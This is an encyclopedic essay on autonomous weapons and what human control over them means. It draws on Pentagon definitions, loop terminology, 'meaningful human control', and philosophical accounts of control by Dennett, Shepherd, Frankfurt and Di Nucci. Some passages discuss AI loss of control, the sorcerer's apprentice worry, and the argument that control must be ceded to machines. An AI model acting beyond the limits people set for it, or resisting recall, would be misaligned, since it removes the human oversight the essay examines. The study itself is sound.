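# The Concept of Control and Autonomous Weapons

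## Autonomous weapons and the demand for human control

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets by itself once someone has activated it. Diplomats usually call it a lethal autonomous weapon, and campaigners call it a killer robot. Many governments, lawyers and humanitarian groups hold that people must keep control over the use of force by such weapons, but they disagree about what that would involve. Some of the disagreement is about military technology. Much of it is more general, because philosophers have never agreed on what it means for a person to control anything, let alone a machine the person isn't operating.

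### What makes a weapon autonomous

Discussions of autonomous weapons usually start with the definition in *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the US Department of Defense directive that governs American weapons of this kind. There, an autonomous weapon system is any weapon that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", where "engage" means attack.

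Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the first version of the directive in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026), and the definition has barely changed since. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the 2023 version replaced "a human operator" with "an operator". This makes little difference, since the 2023 glossary defines an operator as a person. Larger changes may follow, because in June 2026 President Trump gave the department 90 days to update the directive and told it to review the text every year (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). The wording quoted above is from the January 2023 version.

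An autonomous weapon is defined by what it does, not by how it looks or whether it uses artificial intelligence. Many military drones are not autonomous, and some autonomous weapons use no AI, according to Anews, a Turkish news outlet. For example, an aircraft with advanced software is not an autonomous weapon if a crew on the ground picks every target, but a simple device with a sensor and a trigger may well be one.

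### The steps of an attack

Suppose an army wants to stop tanks moving down a road. A person or a machine must find an object, identify it as an enemy tank and not a tractor, select it as the target, approve the attack, strike, and assess the result and whether to strike again. Soldiers call this sequence a kill chain. The debate centres on selecting the target and applying force to it, which lawyers and diplomats call the critical functions.

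The Department of Defense counts a weapon as *semi-autonomous* as long as an operator decides which individual targets or which specific group to attack. Software can do nearly everything else: acquire, track and identify potential targets, rank the selected ones, time the shot and guide the munition to its target.

A human still approves an autonomous weapon's attacks, but earlier and in broader terms. A commander who activates such a weapon approves attacks on whatever fits a certain description, within some area and for some time, rather than an attack on a particular tank. This is why, as Anews notes, the operator may not know precisely which target the weapon will strike, or when and where.

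It is also debatable how much of the kill chain belongs to the weapon. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating the kill chain as a weapon system in its own right and rewriting the definition accordingly. The definition would then cover the links that pass target information from a sensor to a launcher, as well as the launcher itself.

### In, on and out of the loop

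A second set of terms describes the human's role in an attack. With a human *in the loop*, no attack happens until a person approves it. With a human *on the loop*, the weapon attacks unless a person stops it. With a human *out of the loop*, nobody can approve or stop an attack once the weapon is active.

Militaries put people on the loop largely because approval takes time. When many missiles are coming at a ship at once, a crew that had to approve every interception could lose the ship. The Department of Defense exempts some weapons used against sudden or massed attacks from the review by senior officials that other autonomous weapons need. To qualify, the weapons must defend bases, ships or vehicles, fire only at equipment, and be supervised by an operator. They still count as autonomous because they can select and engage targets without waiting for the operator, even though the operator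 can override them.

These terms matter politically. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV in June 2026, describes a revision of American targeting doctrine that officials had approved in April without announcing it. The new text describes present practice as "human in the loop" and anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which is roughly a move from a human in the loop to a human on the loop. A Pentagon official responded that a human "is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". The official was describing the present and the doctrine a possible future, so the two statements don't strictly contradict each other, but they do suggest different directions for policy.

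### Five weapons on the scale

This section applies the vocabulary to five weapons, old and new. One of them, the *loitering munition*, is a drone that waits over an area and attacks whatever its sensors match to a target profile.

| Weapon | Who or what picks the target | What a person can do after release | Place on the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thrown spear | The thrower | Nothing | In the loop |
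| Remotely piloted drone | The crew | Watch, steer, hold fire, turn back | In the loop |
| Homing missile | The operator, before launch | Often nothing | In the loop, if the crew aims it properly |
| Loitering munition | Its sensors and software, unless a person must confirm | Call it off, if there is a working link | Usually on or out of the loop |
| Landmine | Its trigger, set off by whoever or whatever comes along | Nothing, short of clearing it | Out of the loop |

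Spears and drones both count as "in the loop" weapons, though people have very different degrees of control over them. *Who's to Blame (Part 2)* (Scherer, 2016) describes the Predator and the Reaper, two American drones, as little more than elaborate remote-controlled planes. They don't take off, select a target or launch a missile without direct human input, their operators follow the whole mission on live video, and if the radio link fails they fly in circles or go home. A spear-thrower has no such control after the throw and can only watch if the spear misses or hits the wrong man. The term "in the loop" means only that a person picked the target and committed to the attack, which is true in both cases.

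A weapon's classification depends on how people use it as well as on how engineers built it. The Department of Defense classes "fire and forget" homing missiles, which steer themselves to the target after launch, as semi-autonomous only if crews follow procedures that make it as likely as possible that, when the missile's seeker switches on, the only targets within its reach are those the operator selected. If a crew instead fires the same missile towards a stretch of sea with several ships on it, hoping it finds a suitable target, the seeker makes the selection.

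Distance from the target matters less to human control than one might expect. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, consider a fighter pilot who fires at an enemy aircraft too far away to see. The pilot has perhaps a few seconds and relies entirely on sensors and computers to know that the enemy is there, while other computers guide the missile. They assume that this pilot has meaningful control, and that any definition implying otherwise would be a bad one.

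The classification of a loitering munition depends on the operator's order. The Department of Defense distinguishes a specific target group, such as one particular formation of tanks, from a general class, such as all tanks of a certain model. A munition sent after that formation is semi-autonomous because the operator has selected the target, while one sent to circle and hit any tank of that model is autonomous. In the autonomous case, a human is on the loop if someone can call off the munition, and out of the loop if the communications link is dead or never existed. A munition that must send back a picture and wait for approval belongs with the drone, higher in the table.

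Whether a landmine is an autonomous weapon depends on how broadly one interprets "select". The Department of Defense does not have to decide, because the directive excludes mines. Anews describes autonomous weapons as attacking on the basis of sensor information and target characteristics fixed in advance. A pressure plate is a sensor of sorts, and the characteristic is a certain weight. One could reply that the mine selects nothing and that the victim walks onto it. Either way, the mine is a useful limiting case. It has no AI, nobody approves its particular attacks or can recall it, and the soldier who laid it does not know who will step on it or in what year.

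### Where "meaningful human control" came from

Most of this debate uses the phrase "meaningful human control", which comes from Article 36, a British disarmament campaign group. Horowitz and Scharre trace its first use to a report the group published in 2013 on the British government's thinking about autonomous weapons. Heather Roff, who developed the concept with the group's head, Richard Moyes, from 2014, credits him with coining the phrase. Moyes asked for meaningful human control over *individual attacks*. In the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Magnifying human confusion*, Roff recalls that in private he cheerfully called it a "political concept", meant to get states to the negotiating table.

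The phrase "meaningful human control" succeeded politically, becoming a major theme of the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons by May 2014. Governments have since extended those talks through 2028. The phrase was less successful as a definition. Horowitz and Scharre warned in 2015 that without an agreed meaning, it might only shift the argument to what "meaningful" means, and states still disagree about what exactly such control requires.

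People want humans to control autonomous weapons for three reasons. Human control is supposed to keep attacks lawful and accurate, so that weapons strike combatants rather than civilians and one fault doesn't lead to a long run of wrong targets. It is also supposed to ensure that someone is responsible when the wrong people die. Finally, it is supposed to respect the human dignity of the people attacked, which on this view forbids leaving the decision to kill them to a machine.

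The same kind of control may not serve all three. Thorough testing, for example, might satisfy someone who wants accuracy without addressing concerns about dignity. Horowitz and Scharre ask what objection would remain if a future weapon complied with every rule of war. On one view, none would, because control is only a means of ensuring that weapons can comply with the law. On the other, control is a separate requirement, and a weapon that failed to meet it should be illegal even if it complied with every other rule.

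### Can a weapon be both autonomous and under control?

The definition of an autonomous weapon seems to conflict with the demand for human control. If the weapon acts without further human input once activated, then perhaps nobody controls it from that point on, and insisting on human control means rejecting such weapons. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, asks whether a system that chooses its own actions for a time can be under meaningful human control, and answers that it depends on what one means by "meaningful" and "control". The International Committee of the Red Cross, in a passage Devitt quotes, treats the difficulty of anticipating and limiting the effects of these weapons as a "loss of human control and judgement". But Devitt also points out that militaries have been controlling weapons through software for more than forty years.

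Part of the disagreement is about what "control" means. Scherer uses the word only for the power to intervene in real time. He uses "direction" for setting the terms of a weapon's operation, from its programming to orders on the battlefield, and "monitoring" for watching what it does. The White House uses "controllability" in a similarly narrow way, for the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. If control means only this, a weapon that nobody can recall is out of control by definition.

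But then a spear in flight is also out of control, as are many homing missiles, and hardly anyone who calls for human control over weapons has those in mind. Roff argues in her essay for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law that nobody has ever had absolute physical control over a weapon after releasing it, from slings to nuclear warheads. She concludes that the control worth asking for consists of the rules and processes people set up around the weapon.

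The comparison with the spear is imperfect, though. The thrower gives no further input because the target is already settled, whereas the target is still open when someone activates an autonomous weapon and leaves it to operate. This raises the question of whether a person who has decided only something less specific than the particular target can still be in control of the attack.

Control involves at least being able to steer what happens towards what one wants. An owner whose dog comes when called can do this. Making a difference to what happens is not enough. Someone who leaves the garden gate open affects where the dog spends the afternoon, since it would otherwise have stayed on the lawn, but they can't make it go to the park and keep off the road. They have *causal influence* over the dog's movements but no control over them.

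Anyone who activates a weapon has causal influence over the deaths that follow, but so do the engineer who wrote its software and the minister who funded it. If causal influence were enough for control, even a landmine would count as being under human control. Two commanders might launch the same loitering munition, with no radio link, in very different circumstances. One sends it over a patch of open sea for ten minutes, where the only vessels that match its target description are enemy warships. The other sends it over a town for a day, to attack any vehicle of roughly the right shape. Both commanders are out of the loop after launch, but the first has settled nearly everything about what the munition will hit, while the second has settled very little. The Department of Defense already requires something like the first commander's precautions. Its weapons must complete their attacks within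 a time and an area that fit the commander's intentions, or else break off or ask for more input. Some accounts of control would say that the first commander controls the weapon because of these arrangements. Others would say that this commander, too, has only released the weapon, though within much tighter limits.

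## Control as the ability to bring about what one intends

Whether either commander controls the attack depends on what control is. Philosophers and engineers have proposed general definitions, meant to cover cars, thermostats and darts as well as weapons. Most of them share the idea that to control something is to be able to make it do what one wants.

### Dennett's definition

In *Elbow Room* (1984), a book about free will, the American philosopher Daniel Dennett defined control in this sense, writing that A controls B if A can drive B into whichever of B's normal states A wants B to be in. A driver controls a car if she can make it speed up, slow down, turn or stop as she likes. She doesn't have to be able to make it fly, because flying isn't one of a car's normal states.

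Under this definition, a controller has the power to put a thing into whichever of a range of states the controller wants. Wind and gravity are not controllers because they have no wants, even though a gust can blow a leaf into any corner of a garden.

The range of states matters because someone may be able to bring about some of them and not others. A loitering munition can circle, attack one vehicle or another, or break off. An operator who can launch it but can't choose the vehicle or call it back controls only a small part of that range. It also matters whether the states are those of a group or of its individual members. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) treats a herder with a dog as in control of the flock because the herder can move it as a whole, without directly controlling each sheep at all times. Similarly, a commander who sends twenty munitions against a column of trucks may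 control whether the column is attacked but not which truck each munition hits.

The power is an ability, and people can have it without using it. A driver who lets her car coast down a straight road still controls it if she could brake. Conversely, a passenger whose train is going exactly where she wants has no control over the train, since it would have gone there whatever she wanted. (Fischer and Ravizza, whose work on responsibility comes up later, describe a kind of control that doesn't need this power over alternatives.)

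Dennett (2019) illustrates the difference between causation and control by comparing a radio-controlled plane with a cannonball. The pilot can turn the plane whenever she likes, whereas the gunner causes the cannonball's whole flight but can't change it after firing.

Still, the gunner seems to have had some control over where the ball landed. Before firing, a gunner who knew roughly how the ball would fly could have made it land on the bridge, the road or the empty field. Dennett's definition therefore needs to specify when someone has control. The gunner controls the point of impact until the moment of firing, and after that nobody controls the ball. The same is true of someone throwing a spear.

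### Getting what one wants by accident

Dennett's definition covers who has control, but not whether someone exercised it on a given occasion. Exercising control takes more than wanting something and having that want cause it to happen, as the American philosopher Donald Davidson showed in 1973. He imagined a climber holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and knows that he could be rid of them by loosening his hold. This thought unnerves him so badly that his hands loosen and the other man falls. The climber's want caused what he wanted, but he had lost control of his hands and didn't let go on purpose.

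In Davidson's case, the climber never quite decides to let go. In *The contours of control*, the philosopher Joshua Shepherd (2013) retells a case from Alfred Mele, another philosopher of action, in which the agent has a full intention. A philosopher intends to knock over a glass to distract a commentator. The intention upsets him, his hand starts to shake, and the shaking knocks over the glass.

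Philosophers call it *deviant causation* when an intention causes the intended result, but in the wrong way. In the cases of the climber and the glass, the deviation occurs between the mind and the movement of the hand. It can also occur after the movement, as in another of Davidson's examples. Jones fires a rifle at a man and misses by a long way, but the noise scares a herd of pigs, which trample the man to death. Jones fired in order to kill him and did cause his death.

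What happened to Jones can easily happen with weapons, because many events come between firing a weapon and destroying its target. Suppose an operator fires a missile at a tank. The missile loses track of the tank and hits a nearby fuel truck instead, and the burning truck destroys the tank. The report may record the target as destroyed, even though the operator did not destroy it by exercising control.

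To rule out these cases, Harry Frankfurt required that the person guide the movement while it is happening. This avoids a problem with saying only that the intention must cause the result *in the right way*, and that the right way is the controlled way. *Intentional action and knowledge-centered theories of control* (Carter and Shepherd, 2023) describes a common line of thought on which intentional action is no accident because it involves control, and control rules out accident. If we then explain control as causing things in a non-accidental way, the explanation is circular.

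Another solution is to consider what would have happened in other circumstances. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) sets out two conditions for a mental state to make the right sort of difference to an action: the person would not have acted without the mental state, and with it the person would also have acted in other, similar circumstances. Davidson's climber meets the first condition, because he would have held on if he had not wanted to be rid of the weight. But he fails the second, because with a slightly steadier nerve or a drier rope, he would have held on despite the same want.

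### Being able to do it again

Shepherd bases his account of control on this idea. His main example is Frankie, a very bad baseball player. After seeing a film about believing in oneself, Frankie steps up to bat, shuts his eyes, intends to hit a home run, swings, and hits one. He had what Shepherd calls causal potency, meaning that his intention could produce a home run in those exact circumstances. But he could not reliably do it again. Had the ball come in one mile per hour faster or an inch higher, or had his arms been a little more tired, he would almost certainly have missed.

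For Shepherd, then, having control means being able to carry out an intention repeatedly and flexibly, even when conditions change somewhat. He turns this into a measure. Take a person's plan, a standard for how closely the result has to match it, and a set of circumstances in which the person tries to carry out the plan. Then

degree of control = circumstances in which the person meets the standard ÷ all circumstances in the set.

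In *The Shape of Agency*, Shepherd (2021) gives a later version, which adds that the plan must help to cause what the person does in each of those circumstances.

Control measured this way comes in degrees, and a person's degree of control depends on how close to the target counts as success. Shepherd's dart player, Bill, aims at the bullseye in 100 different circumstances. His dart hits it 11 times, lands within an inch of it 46 times, and lands within five inches 82 times. His control is therefore 0.11 for hitting the bullseye, 0.46 for landing within an inch, and 0.82 for landing within five inches. People who disagree about whether an artillery crew controls its fire may simply have different distances in mind.

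The circumstances matter as much as the standard. Some players throw well in their own pub with their own darts but badly anywhere else, while a professional throws well in most places and with most darts. Pressure also matters. In the 2013 paper, Shepherd distinguishes "cold" control, which a person has when no fear or conflicting desire interferes, from "hot" control, which a person has despite them. Nic, a basketball player who makes 91% of his free throws, keeps missing the ones that decide the game. Soldiers who shoot well on a range but badly under fire have the same problem.

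These circumstances are mostly hypothetical, so people can exercise control the first time they try something, provided they would also have succeeded in similar conditions. This makes the measure hard to apply to a new weapon, because the army wants to know how the weapon would perform in thousands of situations that haven't arisen but has only a few dozen tests.

This measure lets Shepherd explain deviant causation without circularity. A person exercises control when the result falls within their normal range and comes about in the ways their successes normally do. A golfer whose ball bounces off a tree onto the fairway doesn't exercise control, because she doesn't normally reach the fairway that way. The pig and rope cases fail for the same reason, since frightening pigs isn't a dependable way to kill someone and trembling isn't a dependable way to drop a rope when one wants to.

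Suppose Dwight makes half his free throws. He takes two shots in the same way, but a tiny random variation makes one go in and the other miss. Shepherd denies that Dwight exercised more control over the shot that went in. If that is right, we can learn little about control from a single attack. An operator whose missile hit a tank may have had no more control than a colleague who fired an identical missile with the same care and missed by chance.

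### Feedback and variety

Engineers have long studied how to improve a success rate, and they start from the difference between open-loop and closed-loop control. In open-loop control, the controller acts without measuring the result. A toaster, for example, heats for two minutes whether the bread is fresh or frozen. In closed-loop control, also called feedback control, the controller measures the result, compares it with a desired value (the set-point), and acts to reduce the difference.

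Kuilman's (2025) dissertation on the control of AI systems, *AI that Glitters is not Gold*, gives the example of a good espresso machine, which uses a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller to hold the water at the right temperature. At each moment the controller calculates the error, the gap between the set-point and the measured temperature. It then sets the heater by adding the current error, the error accumulated so far, and the rate at which the error is changing, each multiplied by a constant that the engineer has chosen. If the water cools, the error grows and the controller turns up the heater, whatever caused the cooling.

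An unguided rocket is open-loop once it leaves the tube. A heat-seeking missile is closed-loop, since it keeps measuring the direction of the heat source and steering towards it. This makes the missile much better at hitting what it has locked on to. But feedback corrects errors only in what the system was designed to measure. The missile measures the direction of the heat and not whose engine produces it, so feedback does not help an operator whose missile has locked on to the wrong engine.

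In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby gave a general condition for successful control, which he called the law of requisite variety. Roughly, a regulator needs as much variety in its responses as there is in the disturbances it has to counter.

Suppose a missile may meet any of D disturbances, such as a crosswind or a decoy flare, and has R possible responses. Suppose also that no response gives the same outcome against two different disturbances. Then each response can produce a hit against at most one disturbance, so R responses can produce a hit against at most R disturbances. The same holds for every other outcome, so even the best choice of responses leaves at least D ÷ R different outcomes. With twelve disturbances and three responses, there are at least four outcomes, and the operator wants only one of them.

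Ashby's law sets the minimum variety of responses a regulator needs, but meeting that minimum doesn't guarantee success. The responses also have to be the right ones, and the regulator has to be able to tell the disturbances apart. An espresso machine's controller has only a few responses, which are enough for hot water, but Kuilman points out that it would have no means of dealing with video from a self-driving car.

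One can satisfy the law by adding responses, which is much of what sensors and software do for a weapon, or by reducing the disturbances. The commander who sent the munition over open sea for ten minutes took the second approach. That munition was no more capable than the one over the town, but it faced far fewer disturbances. Both approaches are harder in war than in a coffee machine, because the enemy deliberately creates new disturbances.

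### Does a thermostat control anything?

Engineers say that a thermostat controls the temperature of a room. On Dennett's definition this is doubtful, unless a thermostat has wants. A looser idea of a want would allow the engineers' usage, and Shepherd takes a similar approach in his 2021 book. He allows that a system has control if we can model its behaviour in terms of goal-states and processes that drive it towards them, but adds that such a system may not be an agent.

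Winning, in *Open-Ended Control vs. Closed-Ended Control*, explains that a scientist may call the set-point of a feedback system its goal, but the explanation of how the system works needs only a tendency to move towards that value. Winning contrasts this with an *open-ended* controller, which we can rely on to pick whatever response is appropriate because it is appropriate. A thermostat is not such a controller, since it keeps the heating on even when someone has left a window open in winter.

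*Reframing AI Loss of Control* defines being in control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, a thermostat isn't in control, because it helps to achieve a goal but can't set one. A householder who sets the thermostat to 21 degrees controls the temperature through the thermostat, which keeps the room at 21. In a post on the Alignment Forum, tsvibt (2022) calls this arrangement control transmission, in which X controls Z by controlling how Y controls Z.

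Good regulation therefore does not guarantee human control. Suppose a landlord has locked a tenant's thermostat at 17 degrees. The device works perfectly and the temperature hardly moves, but the tenant, who would like 21, has no control over it because the landlord chose the setting and locked it.

A person who can set a machine may also set it badly. *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem*, an essay on what it means for people to control machines, traces this worry to Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics. The essay recalls one of Wiener's favourite illustrations, Goethe's poem about a sorcerer's apprentice who enchants a broom to fetch water and then can't make it stop. The hall floods because the broom does just what the apprentice told it to do.

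A thermostat controls the temperature in the engineer's sense, and it is also a means of control for whoever sets it. Both descriptions can be true, but they refer to different kinds of control. A missile with excellent guidance is under control in the engineer's sense, but whether a person controls the attack depends on who set the missile's goal and whether a different choice by that person would have led to a different result.

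### Two rockets

In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, a soldier wants to hit a particular enemy truck and can use either of two rockets. The first flies wherever the soldier points it. It hits the truck in 90% of trials in calm conditions, but in only 20% when smoke hides the truck. The second steers itself towards the truck with a sensor that smoke doesn't affect, and it hits in 80% of trials in both conditions.

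| Trials | Hand-aimed rocket | Guided rocket |
|---|---|---|
| Calm only | 90% | 80% |
| Smoky only | 20% | 80% |
| Half calm, half smoky | 55% | 80% |

Which rocket gives the soldier more control over whether the truck gets hit depends on the set of circumstances, which is all that changes between the rows of the table. The guided rocket gives much more control over an even mix of trials, but the hand-aimed one gives more over calm trials alone. The two are level when about 86% of the trials are calm, because 0.9 × 6/7 + 0.2 × 1/7 = 0.8.

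Shepherd accepts this sort of result. He considers someone whose control over reaching a goal is 0.8 in one set of circumstances, 0.7 in another and 0.26 in a third, and he refuses to treat any of these numbers, or their average, as the person's real degree of control. Averaging loses information about why the person fails. He compares control to fragility, using an example from David Manley and Ryan Wasserman. One object breaks easily in the hands of a giant but is too strong for any human to break. Another breaks at a light touch, but giants can't touch anything lightly. Humans will say the second object is the fragile one, giants will say the first is, and Shepherd sees no need to ask who is right.

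That is a reasonable attitude for a philosopher, but if an army has to buy one of the rockets, someone must decide how much the smoky cases count. The people who decide may have their own interests; for example, a company selling the hand-aimed rocket would prefer to hold its trials on clear days.

For a given mission, the relevant circumstances are the ones in which the soldier may have to fire, weighted by how likely they are, so the choice of circumstances isn't arbitrary. But people often don't know these circumstances in advance, and the enemy can change them. If the enemy learns that the hand-aimed rocket is useless in smoke, they will use more smoke.

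It is also easy to overlook a whole kind of circumstance. All the trials in the table could have taken place on an empty range with a single truck on it. They would then show how often each rocket hits a truck, but not how often it picks the *right* truck on a road with a school bus and two delivery vans. I expect, though the invented example cannot show it, that many real disputes over whether a weapon is controllable are about which circumstances to count, and that both sides quote correct figures.

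### Is this only reliability?

One might object that a success rate measures reliability rather than control, since many things are reliable without anyone controlling them. The sun rises every morning, so someone who intends it to rise has a success rate of 100% but does not control it.

This example is not a counterexample to Shepherd's account, because he requires the person's plan to help cause what happens, and our plans have no effect on the sun. He identifies control with the causal properties of the person, and perhaps of their equipment, that explain their success rate, rather than with the rate itself.

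A harder case is a rocket built to hit one particular bridge. It never misses, and launching it causes the hit, so an officer who wants to destroy the bridge has a success rate of 100%. But if the officer wants to hit the railway station instead, or to call off the attack after launch, the rocket is useless. Dennett's definition handles this case better because it requires that A can bring about *whichever* state A wants. Shepherd measures control over one intention at a time, so to capture the rocket's limitation we have to measure success over several intentions, including the intention not to attack.

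Vague intentions cause trouble as well. Suppose the commander who sent a munition over a town for a day intended only that it hit some vehicle of roughly the right shape, and it does so in 95% of circumstances. On Shepherd's measure, the commander has a great deal of control with respect to *that* intention. If the intention was to hit only enemy vehicles, the rate might be 40%. Someone who lays a landmine can also get an excellent score by intending to blow up whoever comes along. So we have to choose a suitable set of circumstances and also judge whether the intention is specific enough to be worth controlling, which a success rate doesn't measure.

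This leaves a doubt about whose reliability we are measuring. If a recruit with ten minutes' training fires the guided rocket and also hits in 80% of trials, with or without smoke, the figure seems to describe the rocket more than the recruit. Shepherd could reply that the tools around people count as part of their physical make-up, a view he finds plausible in the 2013 paper. We often treat machines this way. Power steering lets a weak driver turn a heavy lorry as sharply as a strong driver can, and we still consider the weak driver in control. But the driver keeps steering all the way round the bend, while the recruit does nothing after launch.

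## Whether control requires operating the weapon directly

A recruit who fires a guided rocket and then watches it fly is no longer operating it. Some people would say that the recruit is no longer controlling it either, and that a weapon is under human control only while a person is operating it. Others reply that people can control weapons without operating them, as they do many other things. The two sides don't always mean the same thing by "direct" control.

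### Four meanings of "direct"

A soldier who kills with a bayonet acts directly in at least four ways. He is in *bodily contact* with the weapon until it strikes, and he is *near in space* to the person he kills. He is also *near in time* to the death, since he decides to kill only moments before it. There is *no other decision-maker*, because nobody and nothing else picks the victim.

These four things occur together in a bayonet charge, but some can easily be present without the others. A poisoner may poison a decanter in the victim's dining room and be abroad by the time anyone drinks from it. Someone who phones a hired killer and orders a shot when the victim is already in the killer's sights is far away but close in time, and the killer can still refuse to shoot.

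| Weapon | Bodily contact | Near in space | Near in time | No other decision-maker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remotely piloted drone | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Homing missile, properly aimed | No | Usually not | Usually | Yes for the choice of target, no for the steering |
| Loitering munition that finds its own target | No | Usually not | Often not | No |

A drone's crew may be thousands of miles from the aircraft. The philosopher of technology Peter Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, notes that such drones can take off, land and circle a place automatically, while people still make every decision about targeting and firing. A homing missile takes over the steering, but not the choice of target if its crew has aimed it properly, and it usually arrives within seconds or minutes. A loitering munition may circle for hours before its software matches something to the target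 profile, so it often lacks all four kinds of directness. (Some people deny that software can decide anything. For the table, it is enough that the operator hasn't settled which target the munition will hit.)

Few people in this debate think control requires physical contact or proximity. Even Asaro, who wants a ban on autonomous weapons, describes drones as being under direct human control. The dispute is about whether a person still has control when the attack comes later and something else selects the target. A drone's crew has *direct control*, meaning control through one's own present actions, by hand or by remote link. A commander who launches a loitering munition has at most *delegated control*, which means assigning a task to a person or machine and setting the conditions for carrying it out. Critics of autonomous weapons doubt that this amounts to control over the attack.

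### What happens beyond the body

One argument against requiring directness is that people act directly on very little. George's *Action, Behavior, and Bodily Movement* takes as its epigraph Donald Davidson's remark that "We never do more than move our bodies; the rest is up to nature." A woman lights a room by flipping a switch, and she flips the switch by moving her finger. She doesn't move her finger by doing anything else, so on Davidson's view her part ends there, and the wiring turns on the light.

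A woman who flips a light switch, a rifleman who fires and a commander who launches a munition each move a finger. After that, the rifleman relies on a cartridge and a bullet, and the commander on an engine, a sensor and some software. If people could control only what they act on directly, the woman wouldn't control the light, and neither the rifleman nor the commander would control a death.

This shows that a person can control an outcome through intermediate steps, but not that control survives every kind of intermediate step. In Davidson's own example, a rifleman shoots at a man and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs that tramples the man to death. The rifleman caused the death he intended without controlling it. The remaining question is which chains of events preserve control.

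Some philosophers think Davidson drew the boundary in the wrong place. McGinn, in *Action and Trying*, points out that the body is part of nature too. A patient with a paralysed arm can try to lift it and fail, so perhaps trying is all we ever strictly do. If so, bodily contact looks even less special. Others move the boundary outwards. According to a passage printed on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2011), hammering and skiing are extended bodily movements, rather than bodily movements that cause a hammer or skis to move.

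Someone who thinks control must be direct could use the idea of extended movements to distinguish a hammer from a munition that has flown away. A drone might also count as an extension of its crew, who steer it and see the results at once. But a spear that has left the hand is no more an extension of the thrower than the munition is of the commander. The idea therefore separates things people are still steering from things they have released, and it is hard to see why only the former should count as controlled, since a cook controls how long a cake bakes by setting a timer and leaving the room.

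### The driver who does nothing

Harry Frankfurt's view, mentioned earlier, is that a person acts only if they guide the movement while it is happening. In his sense, a person can guide a movement without constantly steering it. "The Problem of Action" (1978) describes a driver whose car is coasting downhill under gravity alone. The driver is satisfied with the car's speed and direction and never intervenes. Frankfurt thought the driver was still guiding the car, because he was prepared to intervene if necessary and was in a position to do so more or less effectively.

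Guiding a car requires being both prepared to intervene and in a position to do so. A driver who has fallen asleep with a foot beside the brake isn't guiding the car, because he is in a position to intervene but isn't prepared to. Nor is a driver whose brakes and steering have failed, since he can't intervene, though he may be desperate to.

In *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci calls the ability to intervene a passive form of control. He wants a passive form because it avoids a circular explanation of action. If a movement is an action because we control it, and controlling is itself something we have to do, then we are explaining action in terms of another action. The ability to intervene avoids this problem because having an ability isn't a further action.

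On this account, a loitering munition with a working radio link can be under someone's guidance for hours without receiving any commands, if an operator is ready to call it off. The driver example therefore refutes the simplest demand for direct control, that a person must always be doing something to the weapon. The next section, on supervision, covers whether real operators are as ready as Frankfurt's driver.

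This account may be too generous. A driving instructor with a second brake pedal is also ready to intervene, so the instructor seems to meet Frankfurt's conditions for guiding the car along with the learner. Di Nucci accepts a similar result in *Frankfurt vs. Frankfurt*, which discusses a man called Black who stands ready to take over another man's brain but never has to. Di Nucci suggests that Black takes part in what the other man does simply because he could have intervened. If so, several people may guide one munition, including a general who has never looked at the screen but is able and prepared to order its recall.

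Frankfurt's account is stricter about what machines do on their own. Frankfurt called behaviour purposive when it adjusts to forces that would otherwise disrupt it. A homing missile behaves this way, but so does a pupil that widens in the dark, and widening it is not something the person does. Frankfurt therefore distinguished purposive movements that the person guides from those that some other mechanism guides. The missile's corrections may help the operator hit the target without being part of the operator's guidance.

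### Giving up control in order to gain it

Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio defend delegation more broadly in *Who's Afraid of Robots?* (2014). They reject what their subtitle calls "the ideal of direct control", and argue that a lack of direct, conscious control is not in itself a reason to fear machines. They distinguish control, which is a capacity, from controlling, which is an activity, and say a person can have one without the other. A competent walker has control over her steps without attending to them. A security guard who watches a bank's entrance all night is controlling, but if thieves are robbing the bank from underneath, the guard has no control over whether they succeed.

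People delegate tasks to their own bodies all the time. A practised tennis player no longer looks at the racket, and most of us type a PIN without thinking about the digits. According to Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio, people stop paying attention because they have become better at the whole task. They think people can delegate tasks to machines in the same way. The lights in their office corridor come on when someone walks through the door, which saves energy that lazy or forgetful people would waste. The department may have gained control of its energy consumption by automating the switch.

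One could object that a trained arm, unlike a machine, is part of the person. Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio reply that bodies malfunction too, and that people can be as ignorant of their own minds as of their equipment. They cite Freudian slips, and experiments in which people who had read words associated with old age walked more slowly without realising why. Because other researchers have disputed those experiments, they make this part of the argument conditional on the results being sound.

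But their comparison with habit is less reassuring when people can't take back a task they have given to a machine. They quote the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who contrasts a mountaineer crossing icy rocks in the dark, thinking about every movement, with people walking on a pavement by habit. A pedestrian who reaches a patch of ice can start thinking about each step, as the mountaineer does. We leave our steps to habit while remaining ready to take control of them again, much as Frankfurt's driver lets gravity move the car.

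Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio prefer direct, conscious control to delegation when an automatic routine may conflict with a person's wider goals, or when somebody else may take over the routine and turn it against that person. Both are familiar risks with weapons, since a target profile may fit an ambulance and an enemy may break into the software.

*The Control Paradox* (Di Nucci, 2020) develops the argument at book length. People often introduce new technology to improve their control over a task, then fear that it is taking control away from them. *Responsibility beyond Control* (van de Poel and Sand, 2023) quotes Di Nucci's statement of the paradox: "In order to increase (or improve) control, we must cede it." His reason is that software is better than we are at controlling cars and many other things. According to The Living Library, Di Nucci also applies the idea to politics, where citizens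 hand power to representatives in order to govern themselves better, then feel powerless because they no longer exercise it directly.

This seems paradoxical partly because "control" can mean either of two things distinguished in the previous section. Shepherd measures a person's rate of success at some goal, while Dennett emphasises the power to bring about whichever of a range of outcomes one wants. Delegation often increases the rate of success but reduces this power. A diner who lets the waiter choose the wine may well get a better bottle, and so be more likely to enjoy the meal, but has less say over which bottle arrives. Similarly, an army that lets software select targets might hit more enemy vehicles but have less say over which ones.

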